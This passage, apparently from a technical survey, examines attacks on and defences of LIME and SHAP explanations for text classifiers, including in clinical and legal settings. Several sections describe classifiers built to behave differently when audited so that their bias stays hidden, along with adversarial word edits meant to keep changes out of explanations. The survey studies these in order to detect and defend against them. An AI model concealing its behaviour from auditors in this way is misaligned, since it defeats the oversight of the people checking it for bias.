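
A large Δ means that the classifier's answers to explanation queries fit its usual behaviour badly.

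| Dataset | LIME, honest classifier | LIME, concealing classifier | SHAP, honest classifier | SHAP, concealing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 identifies every concealing classifier without false alarms, but with LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 do. The values of Δ for LIME had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 over ten repetitions, so this range is no wider than the noise. Carmichael and Scheirer also derived this range from the same experiments, so an auditor working with new data has no tested threshold for LIME.

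Manipulation of LIME is harder to detect because honest classifiers can also have a high Δ. Theirs was as high as 0.11 because their labels for unrealistic cases fit the neighbours less well. The problem could be worse for text, since even honest BERT classifiers become much less accurate on LIME's artificial texts.

A companion algorithm is designed to repair the explanation. It discards artificial cases with suspicious scores, draws new ones and fits the surrogate model to those that pass. In one COMPAS test with LIME, a measure of agreement between the explanation and the features the classifier used was 0.31 for a classifier that did not conceal its behaviour and 0.10 for one that did. The repair raised the concealing classifier's score to 0.31. In one test on the communities data, the repair moved the sensitive feature up only to second place.

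The method needs fairly little data. The detector hardly got worse when Carmichael and Scheirer used only 10% of the COMPAS data as reference cases, and its results settled after about 1,000 artificial cases. Collecting realistic reference cases and getting access to the classifier may still be expensive, and the auditor has to spread out the queries to avoid alerting the owner. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test an owner who conceals the bias only some of the time, and they note that other researchers found infrequent manipulation hard to detect. Their test classifiers each followed a single crude rule, such as predicting high risk for every Black defendant. A classifier that gives race a modest weight would probably be harder to detect.

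### Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores

SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues chose this design because the two methods failed differently on COMPAS. LIME resisted concealment up to a strength of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but failed abruptly above 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but declined gradually. SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until a strength of about 0.75, then also declined gradually.

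This is a small improvement over LIME, and the attacks were designed to defeat LIME or SHAP, not the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison not quite fair. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains honest classifiers well, and users need enough computing power to run both methods.

The combined score is a product, so it is close to zero whenever one of its factors is. An opponent who suppresses a feature's score under one method may therefore suppress the combined score too. Multiplication also loses the sign when both scores are negative. Chauhan and colleagues assume that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative. A word that scores −0.2 with both methods gets a combined score of 0.04, the same as a word that scores 0.2 with both.

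In the original "not bad" example, LIME gives "not" a score of 0.7 and "bad" a score of 0.4, and their Shapley values are 0.3 and 0. SHLIME would give them 0.21 and 0. "Bad" would drop out of the explanation, and the scores would add up to 0.21 instead of the 0.3 that local accuracy requires.

### A certificate for edited texts

Other defences assume that the classifier's owner is honest but the writer of the text is not. Burger and colleagues reworded texts to change LIME's explanation while keeping the label the same. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses the reverse case, in which someone edits a few words to change the label and tries to keep those words out of the explanation. Wang and Jia want to guarantee that the edited words still rank near the top.

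The guarantee requires a classifier that combines predictions on many masked copies of a text. Each copy of a *d*-word text leaves *k* randomly chosen words visible and masks the rest. A base classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. In the text experiments, the base classifier was a BERT model trained on masked texts, and each prediction used 1,000 copies with 20% of the words visible.

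EnsembleSHAP computes its word scores from the same votes. Each copy that votes for the winning label *ŷ* gives a credit of 1/*k* to each of its visible words, and a word's score is its average credit over all copies:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\Pr\bigl(i \in z \text{ and } h(z)=\hat{y}\bigr) = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\bigl(h(z)=\hat{y} \mid i \in z\bigr)$$

Here *z* is a random set of visible words and *h* is the base classifier. Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy shows four of them. If 90% of the copies that show "superb" vote positive, its score is 0.9/20 = 0.045. If 60% of the copies that show "the" vote positive, its score is 0.03. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote, but even irrelevant words get a positive score, so only the ranking is informative. Wang and Jia prove that this ranking matches the ranking by Shapley values for the voting classifier, if the label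 counts as a random guess whenever fewer than *k* words remain.

If editing up to *T* words changes the winning label from A to B, the certificate gives the minimum number of those words that must appear among the top *e* words in the explanation of B.

1. If A leads B by a share Δ of the votes, the edits must win at least Δ/2 of all votes for B.
2. Only copies that show an edited word can change their vote. Every new vote for B gives credit to an edited word, so the edited words' scores for B rise by at least Δ/(2*k*) in total.
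3. An unedited word can gain credit only from copies that it shares with an edited word, which limits how far it can rise.
4. If fewer than *r* edited words reached the top *e*, some edited words would have to rank below unedited ones. When the limits on both groups make this impossible, at least *r* edited words must be in the top *e*.

For a single edited word, one of the paper's two sufficient conditions simplifies to

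$$\frac{d}{2k}\,\Delta + q_{\min} \;\ge\; q_{(e)} + \frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of votes for B, before the edit, among copies that show word *i*. The lowest of these shares is *q*<sub>min</sub> and the *e*th highest is *q*<sub>(*e*)</sub>.

In the 20-word review with four visible words, the explanation might list five words. If A leads by 65% to 35%, with *q*<sub>min</sub> = 0.20 and *q*<sub>(5)</sub> = 0.40, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.56, so an edited word that flips the label is certain to be in the top five. If A leads by 55% to 45%, with *q*<sub>min</sub> = 0.30 and *q*<sub>(5)</sub> = 0.50, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.66, so this condition gives no guarantee. Close votes are therefore the least protected, although they are the easiest to overturn. In practice the software estimates the vote shares from 10,000 copies, so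 the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

The argument is sound for one edit and two labels, but the published proof has gaps beyond that. If three labels have 50%, 40% and 10% of the votes and the edits move 11 points from the leader to the third label, the runner-up wins by 40% to 39% without gaining any votes, which contradicts step 1. AGNews has four labels, so this problem affects one of the three text datasets.

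Step 2 can fail with several edits, even with only two labels. In the 20-word review, 3.2% of the copies show both of two edited words. Suppose those copies switch from B to A, while 8.2% of the copies, each showing one edited word, switch from A to B. B gains 5 points, enough to tie a 55% to 45% vote. But each copy that switches to A takes credit away from both edited words, so their total score rises by little more than a third of what the proof requires. Users should treat certificates for several edits or more than two labels as provisional until someone fixes these gaps in the proof.

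For text, Wang and Jia show the certified rates only as curves. The guaranteed share of edited words rises as the explanation lists more words and falls as the number of edits grows. Their additional curves cover one to three edits.

They also ran actual attacks on 200 texts per dataset, replacing words with synonyms until the label changed. The table shows the average share of edited words that appeared in the top ten.

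| Dataset | Average number of edits | LIME | Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2.5 | 57% | 86% | 84% |
| Full film reviews | 14.3 | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| AGNews | 11.0 | 26% | 52% | 53% |

EnsembleSHAP did far better than LIME but only about as well as Shapley values. On full reviews it missed most of the 14 edited words, though a list of ten words can't hold them all. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia saved computing time by applying LIME and Shapley values to the base classifier, which is not the classifier under attack.

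The same problem affects the test without attacks, in which the researchers deleted the top-ranked 20% of words and counted how often the label changed. On full film reviews, the label changed for 75% of texts with EnsembleSHAP, 33% with Shapley values and 10% with LIME. On sentences from film reviews, the figures were 61%, 53% and 15%.

After the votes have been collected, the explanation takes only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds and the certificate less than half a second. Voting takes a lot of computation, because every prediction needs 1,000 calls to the base classifier and the certificate needs 10,000. The voting classifier was 79% accurate on film-review sentences, where ordinary BERT classifiers usually exceed 90%. It was 86% accurate on full reviews and 91% on AGNews. The certificate can't help an auditor who has to explain an existing classifier of another kind, and it doesn't cover rewordings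 that leave the label unchanged.

### Training for stable explanations of medical text

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) studies rewordings that change the explanation but keep the predicted label. The attack replaces up to 5% of the words in patient reviews and research abstracts, and up to 0.5% in long hospital records. To make the replacements sound natural, it draws them from language models chosen to suit each kind of text. In one patient's review of an antidepressant, changing "happier" to "anything" in "i didn't feel much better or happier" leaves the predicted rating and its probability of 1.0 unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after is −0.32. Many words that had counted in favour of the rating now count against it.

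The defence is to train the classifier on such attacks. For each training text *s*, a search first looks for a damaging rewording:

$$s_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\;\bigl\{(1-\gamma)\,\ell(\tilde{s}) + \gamma\, D\bigl[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\bigr]\bigr\}$$

Training then adjusts the classifier's parameters *θ* to reduce the damage:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_s \bigl\{(1-\delta)\,\ell(s_{\text{adv}}) + \delta\, D\bigl[A(s_{\text{adv}}), A(s)\bigr]\bigr\}$$

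Here ℓ is the classification loss, *A* is the explanation and *D* is the distance between two explanations. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the weight of the explanation in each step. ROPE also guards against the worst case, but it adjusts the explanation and leaves the classifier unchanged.

This training method uses explanations from integrated gradients, so it does not directly protect LIME or SHAP. It requires explanations that are differentiable with respect to the word embeddings, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP delete or mask whole words.

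The largest of the three datasets, Drug Reviews, contains about 215,000 patient reviews, which a RoBERTa classifier sorts into five levels of satisfaction. The table gives the average cosine similarity between explanations before and after the attack. "Adversarial training" uses rewordings that raise the classification loss, and its training objective has no term for explanations.

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on explanations |
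|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Attention weights | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Simple gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Training on explanations made integrated gradients much more stable, and the benefit carried over to DeepLIFT. None of the four methods draws random artificial texts, so sampling noise doesn't complicate these figures as it does for LIME. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable because the similarity of attention weights, which are never negative, can't fall below 0, whereas integrated gradients scores can change sign.

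On Drug Reviews, accuracy rose from 90% with ordinary training to 92% with either kind of robust training. On a set of 1,852 cancer research abstracts, training on explanations raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.65, but the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.73. For the third dataset, hospital discharge summaries that average about 2,500 words, Ivankay and colleagues report no classifier trained on explanations, and they note that such training becomes a bottleneck without high-end graphics cards. Adversarial training left the similarity for integrated gradients at 0.0 on these summaries and lowered the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.60.

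### Resistance, proof and faithfulness

High similarity after an attack shows only that this attack failed. Ivankay and colleagues warn that their method gives no guaranteed bound and that a stronger search could still succeed. The same limit applies to the realistic sampler, the detector and SHLIME. On German credit, knowing the sampler was enough for an opponent to cut its success rate for the top feature from 61% to 17%. A proof covers every attack that meets its conditions, including attacks not yet invented, but no others. EnsembleSHAP's proof doesn't address a dishonest owner, and none of the defences against concealment has a proof.

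Stability is also no evidence of faithfulness. A method that always gave the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 would be useless, but it would get a perfect similarity of 1.00 in the table above and reduce the second term of the training objective to zero. Integrated gradients is constrained by the classifier's outputs, so training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but the objective has no term that rewards faithfulness, and Ivankay and colleagues did not test for it.

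On Drug Reviews, simple gradients were the most stable method even with ordinary training. But in the experiments of Zafar and colleagues, explanations from simple gradients barely depended on whether the classifier had been trained, so stable explanations may not reflect what the classifier learned. A team that adopts robust training could check for this problem by comparing comprehensiveness with the random baseline before and after training.

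EnsembleSHAP's certificate requires that, if an edit changes the label, the edited word ranks in the top *e*, wherever it is in the text. A method that gives a constant explanation, such as always highlighting the first word, would fail when an edit to the second word changed the label.

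## Explanations of clinical text classifiers

Most of the experiments so far used reviews or news items, which are short and easy to read, unlike hospital notes. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen et al., 2025) tested LIME on 467 discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital records, and all the patients had kidney stones. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts longer texts, to predict whether each patient stayed longer than the median for the group. They also criticise SHAP, but they ran only LIME.

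They first removed LIME's ten top-scored tokens one at a time from each of 20 summaries. The classifier's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME had therefore found a few tokens that mattered, but most of the top ten added little.

Miok and colleagues then counted which tokens appeared most often in the top ten for each of 20 summaries, and the resulting list included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such tokens, the most frequent were medical words such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". They regard the unfiltered list as a weakness of LIME, but there are at least three possible reasons for it.

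Sampling noise alone can put words in the top ten. At a standard error of about 0.007 per score, the tenth-largest score in a summary with 400 distinct words would be about 0.016 by chance even if no word mattered. The count also favours words like "and", which occur in every summary, over words like "cystoscopy", which occur in only some.

The classifier may also have actually relied on these tokens. In MIMIC-IV, underscores replace names and dates, and a long stay probably leaves more dates in the record. Doctors write the summary after the stay ends, so it can contain many such clues to the length of the stay. If the classifier used them, LIME correctly highlighted them, and the problem is in the task.

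Finally, "no" is an important word in medical records. Deleting it from "no fever" reverses the finding, so filtering it out of an explanation may hide the most important word in the sentence.

In a third demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to generate 500 artificial texts from it. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these ended "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." and scored 0.778. They take such confidence as a sign that broken texts distort the explanation. They may be right, but they do not report the intact note's score, so it is unclear whether 0.778 is surprising. The intact note also differed from the classifier's training data, which covered only patients with kidney stones.

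They also list instability among LIME's faults, but they infer it from LIME's random sampling and did not compare repeated runs on the same summary. As a remedy, they propose scoring phrases, medical entities or concepts instead of single tokens, but they have not tested this. It would probably reduce sampling noise, as removing whole sentences did for KernelSHAP in Zafar and colleagues' experiments, but the scores would be less precise about which words mattered.

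### What makes clinical notes difficult

The best evidence on what matters in a clinical note comes from medical coding. Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). For the MDACE dataset, professional coders marked the passages that justified each code for 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) analysed these passages. The documents average around 2,000 words, while a marked passage averages about two tokens, so an explanation method has to find very short passages in long documents.

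The wording also varies. The 133 passages that the coders marked for high blood pressure used only eight different wordings, including "hypertension" and "HTN". The 20 they marked for a history of smoking used 19. In one case they marked only "in the distant past", which means nothing without the rest of the sentence about smoking. Word scores have the same problem with "chronic kidney disease", because they divide one concept among three words.

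Repetition can also change a ranking. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes, so the same diagnosis may appear several times. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to the probability of a code if the note mentions hypertension at least once, and 0.3 if it mentions lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. With one mention of each, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. If the note mentions hypertension four times, each mention receives only 0.15, so lisinopril ranks first even though the classifier and the medical facts have not changed.

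The LIME package deletes all four occurrences together, so it avoids this problem, but it still treats "hypertension" and "HTN" as separate words. Comprehensiveness can also fail here, because removing one mention has no effect while another remains.

### Automated diagnosis coding

A coding classifier gives every code its own probability, so each suggested code needs its own explanation. A human coder can use the words it highlights to find the relevant passage and then accept or reject the code. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods for this purpose. The study used a version of PLM-ICD, a coding classifier based on RoBERTa, with a modified final layer.

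They also introduced a method called AttInGrad, which scores token *i* for code *j* as

$$s_{ij} = A_{ji}\,\left\lVert X_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Here *A*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the attention weight, *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token's embedding and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the classifier's output for the code. A token scores highly only if both its attention weight and its gradient term are large. The score is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against a code.

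The table compares the scores for one trained classifier with the passages the coders marked in 61 discharge summaries. The F1 score combines the share of highlighted tokens that the coders had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted.

| Method | F1 score | Marked tokens found in the top five | Codes with no token above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 39.9% | 42.8% | 2.6% |
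| Attention weights | 38.3% | 41.6% | 14.8% |
| LIME | 36.1% | 41.0% | 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 34.4% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 21.5% | 35.0% | 29.9% |

LIME did nearly as well as the best method, while KernelSHAP had the lowest F1 score. Both LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per document on a fast graphics card, which is too slow for most daily work. Because of this run time, Edin and colleagues ran them on only one trained classifier and left them out of the faithfulness tests. The small differences between the top methods may not hold after retraining, since the F1 score for attention weights had a standard deviation of about five points over ten training runs.

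The table reports plausibility. On faithfulness, AttInGrad had a comprehensiveness of 0.86, compared with 0.03 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.22, compared with 0.92 (lower is better). These margins are far larger than those on reviews, where some methods did no better than chance. The random baseline is easier to beat here because a few tokens chosen at random from a 2,000-word summary will almost always miss the few that matter for a given code.

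Attention weights were often high for tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation. These made up 32.2% of the test documents but only 5.8% of the marked passages. When more of the top five tokens were of this kind, plausibility and comprehensiveness were both lower. Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about nearby words at these positions. If so, a high score for a comma might be partly correct, although a coder could not use it.

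Beckh and colleagues found that AttInGrad explanations of their best classifier, which had learned from the coders' marked passages, included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but far fewer matched exactly. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, reviewed the cases with no overlap and judged that about half of these explanations had the same meaning as the marked passage, for instance because the diagnosis appeared elsewhere in the note. Strict matching therefore underrates the explanations.

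Human coders do not provide a fixed standard either, because they differ in the evidence they mark. One team marked just enough evidence to support each code, and another tried to mark all of it. Of the 331 codes that both teams assigned to the same notes, the shorter selection was entirely contained in the longer one for only 55.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had medical professionals mark evidence more fully in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They tested attention weights from three coding classifiers, but not LIME or SHAP. The 200 tokens with the highest attention matched the human evidence with F1 scores of only 3% to 5%, whereas passages chosen by Gemini 2-Flash, a large language model, reached 30%. The 200-token cut-off explains part of this gap. The marked evidence averages about 13 tokens per code, so a method that highlights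 200 tokens per code can't score above about 12%.

Gemini's passages also don't show why the classifier chose a code. The researchers gave Gemini the code and asked which text supported it. Its answer may help a coder. But if the classifier suggests a wrong code because of a formatting quirk, Gemini may still find a sentence that seems to support it.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to mark passages and assign a code to each one, so that the prediction and its evidence come from the same step. Its passages matched those marked by humans much better than PLM-ICD's attention did, with an F1 score of 26.5% compared with 4.1%. But it was worse at coding, with an average F1 score of 53.5% across the 50 most common codes, compared with 61.1% for PLM-ICD.

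### Notes from other hospitals and later years

All these studies used records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), which compared explanations of mortality predictions from clinical notes, says it used MIMIC-III because it was the only public source of its type and scale. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other institutions, languages or coding systems. Li and colleagues used MIMIC-III and the newer MIMIC-IV, but they trained separate classifiers on each, so they did not test how explanations change when a classifier trained on older notes receives newer ones.

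Anonymisation also causes distribution shift, because MIMIC notes have underscores where hospital notes have real names and dates. A classifier that had learned to count underscores in MIMIC would lose that clue when used in a hospital, and explanations computed on MIMIC notes would no longer describe how it behaves.

MDACE is close to an example of concept shift, because its coders assigned new codes to existing notes. Li and colleagues report that the precision of PLM-ICD's top eight codes was 78% on the standard MIMIC-III test set but 55% on MDACE. The two sets contain different selections of notes, so the new codes may not account for the whole gap. Any part of the gap that the new codes do cause cannot be detected from the word scores, because the scores depend only on the classifier.

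### Whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

In clinical coding, an explanation that highlights few or no words seems to be a useful warning that the classifier has missed a code. In Edin and colleagues' main experiments, attention scored no token above the cut-off for 47% of the codes that the standard classifier missed, compared with 9% of those it correctly predicted. Beckh and colleagues found that classifiers were more likely to have missed a code when AttInGrad highlighted only a few words.

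However, a coder normally sees explanations only for the codes that the software suggests. Both studies compared correct suggestions with missed codes and left out wrong suggestions, because these have no marked evidence. They therefore don't show that an explanation with few highlighted words is a sign of a wrong suggestion. Researchers could check this quite easily by comparing the number of highlighted words for right and wrong suggestions.

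In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied attention weights and a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier. They concluded that the software still needs professional coders, even though it predicted codes more accurately than human coders did.

Experiments with clinicians provide more direct evidence, but the main ones concern imaging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. About half saw heatmaps on the X-rays along with the AI's predictions. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73.0% clinicians achieved without AI.

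| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, even though some highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), another imaging study, compared heatmaps with written explanations. Clinicians relied far too much on the AI when its explanations were in fluent prose, though written explanations could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when good advice came with a correct explanation and bad advice with a visibly wrong one. Faithful word scores would not guarantee this, because a classifier can reach the wrong diagnosis from sensible words, and its explanation will then look fine.

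A simpler precaution is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions partly reversed the harm. But the clinicians then failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment, as if they took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The experiment did not test word scores.

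Findings about image explanations may not hold for text. A doctor can read a highlighted phrase in its sentence within seconds and notice that it says "no chest pain", whereas a coloured patch on an X-ray doesn't show which feature the network used there. But a highlighted "pain" may simply look convincing, even when the prediction is wrong. A good experiment would show clinicians the same notes with and without word scores, and include some wrong predictions.

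### Individual patients and model debugging

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual prediction. A heatmap shows which region influenced the model, but the viewer has to guess why, and often guesses too generously. They would rather rely on thorough testing of the model's performance, though they see a use for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing.

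If underscores appear among LIME's top ten tokens for many discharge summaries, a developer can test whether the classifier relies on them by removing them, retraining the classifier and seeing whether accuracy falls. The explanation only has to suggest a good experiment, so it can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Averaging a word's scores over 100 notes also cuts sampling noise by a factor of ten, although it doesn't remove errors that recur in every note.

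A doctor with one patient cannot do any of this, because the doctor has only one explanation, usually from one run, and no second classifier to compare it with. Highlighted words may still help the doctor find a relevant passage in a long note more quickly, but the doctor would have to judge that passage independently of the prediction.

### The FDA's condition on independent review

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It replaces a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary. Software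 has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can include discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

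A text classifier can meet the first two criteria. Urgent uses, such as the guidance's example of an alarm for sepsis or stroke, fail the fourth because a clinician has no time for a review. The guidance also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. Software that fails a criterion remains a medical device under FDA oversight.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also give relevant information about the patient, including which data are missing. Developers may use other approaches if these also allow independent review.

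One of the FDA's examples is closely related to word scores. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites reads a patient's records, including mammography findings, and lists options for follow-up. The program fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which information it uses, whether its training data resemble their own patients, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

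Word scores could help only with the last of these gaps, and only if they are faithful. If a second LIME run ranks different words highest, the clinician still does not know what the key variables were. The guidance mentions usability testing for this criterion but not faithfulness testing, so a developer could present unstable scores in good faith. A careful developer would at least report how much the scores vary between runs and how they compare with the random baseline.

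Even perfectly accurate word scores would leave out much of what a clinician needs to review a recommendation. In the FDA's positive examples, the clinician can check the recommendation against a source outside the software. One program shows how a patient with kidney failure matches the criteria in a treatment guideline, and another identifies the clinical studies whose patients were most similar to the current patient. A high score for "fatigue" shows that the word influenced the classifier, but not whether fatigue is a good medical reason for the recommendation. Word scores alone therefore seem unlikely to satisfy the condition, though they could form part of a fuller explanation.

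### Accidental errors and billing

The errors described so far arise by accident from sampling, training or an awkward text. The attacks on symptom descriptions and the defence in DARE assume an opponent who wants to change the explanation. A doctor who writes a note usually has no reason to do so, but billing is different because the codes for a hospital stay help determine what the insurer pays. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) point out that providers have an incentive to misreport claims for higher payments. They looked for suspicious hospitals in claims data from Medicare, the US insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, and did not study clinical text.

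A provider that wanted to overcharge could add a phrase to the note to trigger a better-paid code. LIME might then highlight that phrase, which would be a faithful explanation of the classifier's output for a fraudulent note. A software vendor could instead tune the classifier towards expensive codes and attach the most persuasive passage to each one. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may convince coders to accept wrong codes, and this could happen without any dishonest intent.

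Sampling noise changes from run to run and should not favour expensive codes, whereas manipulation for profit should push payments upwards and persist when the explanation is repeated. An upward bias does not prove intent, however, because a classifier trained on years of inflated claims will learn to inflate them too. In either case, an auditor would learn more from having independent coders read a sample of the full notes than from the highlighted words, which the provider or vendor may have chosen.

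## Explanations of legal text classifiers

In law, as in medical billing, the person who asks for an explanation of a decision and the organisation that supplies it normally have opposing interests. The person often wants to challenge the decision, while the organisation usually wants to defend it.

In *judgment prediction*, a classifier predicts the outcome of a court case from a description of it. Other classifiers sort legal documents. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary and Sharma, 2026), for example, provides 1,623 Indian documents for testing software that predicts which statutes apply to a set of facts. A classifier can also make a decision about a person, such as rejecting a written job application, and that person may have a right to contest the result.

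The studies of judgment prediction described below evaluated explanations from integrated gradients or *occlusion*, not LIME or SHAP. Occlusion removes or masks a passage and records how much the prediction changes. Like LIME, it depends on how the classifier responds to incomplete texts, but it does not fit a surrogate model.

### Indian Supreme Court cases

For *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) collected about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India. They deleted the closing part of each document, which states the decision, and trained classifiers to predict whether the court had accepted the appeal. The best classifier, built on a BERT-like network called XLNet, was 78% accurate. Five legal experts who read 56 of the cases averaged 94%.

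Malik and colleagues ruled out LIME because the documents, which average more than 3,000 tokens, were too long. Integrated gradients and attention weights highlighted only a few tokens or short phrases. The researchers therefore used occlusion in two stages. They first masked chunks of up to 512 tokens one at a time, then masked single sentences within the chunks that had supported the prediction. The explanation consisted of roughly the top 40% of sentences in each of those chunks.

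These explanations had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.32 to 0.33 with the passages the experts marked. Agreement with one expert reached 0.83 when measured as the shared text divided by the length of the shorter selection. Dividing by the longer selection gave 0.35, so one selection must have been about 2.4 times as long as the other. A short selection can easily fall inside a long one by chance, and Malik and colleagues report no random baseline.

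The classifier relied most on the end of the document, where judges usually give their reasons. That is sensible, but it means the classifier was recognising a decision the court had already explained. A lawyer considering an appeal has no such text, so we can't learn much about real forecasting from either the 78% accuracy or the explanations.

Newer Indian datasets, including PROSLEX and the one in *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024), test explanations that a language model writes in prose. Like the passages Gemini chose for medical codes, these explanations do not necessarily reflect what caused the prediction.

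### Irrelevant cues at the European Court of Human Rights

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found classifiers that relied on artifacts of how the data was assembled. One dataset contains about 11,000 statements of facts, labelled by whether the court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases are labelled "no violation" even though the court ruled them inadmissible, rejecting them on formal grounds without examining the complaint.

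Almost all the inadmissible cases begin with a sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. The classifier therefore learned to associate the word "represented" with "no violation", and inserting the word into a case in which the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction. Because of the missing section, paragraph numbers were also lower in inadmissible cases. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases, the classifier's F1 score fell from 81 to 51, although a classifier trained without them scored 83.

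Both results come from changing the text and observing the prediction, which makes them stronger evidence than a high attribution score for the same cue would be. The researchers found the suspicious words by training simple decision trees and asking a legal expert which of the words the trees used were irrelevant. They then trained the neural classifier to ignore these words, the length of the text and the country involved:

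$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_c}\;\Bigl[L\bigl(C(F(x)),y_c\bigr)-\sum_k \lambda_k\,L\bigl(D_k(F(x)),y_k\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *F* turns the text into an internal representation, *C* predicts the outcome *y*<sub>*c*</sub> from it, and each *D*<sub>*k*</sub> predicts an irrelevant cue *y*<sub>*k*</sub>, such as the country. *L* is the prediction error, and *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of each cue. Because of the minus sign, training favors representations from which the cue is hard to recover.

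The researchers used integrated gradients to score the paragraphs of each case. If an expert had marked *k* paragraphs as relevant, they calculated the percentage of the *k* highest-scoring paragraphs that the expert had marked.

| Task | Random paragraphs | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained to ignore cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the court find any violation? | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
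| Which articles did the court find violated? | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| The same, with the invoked articles given | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

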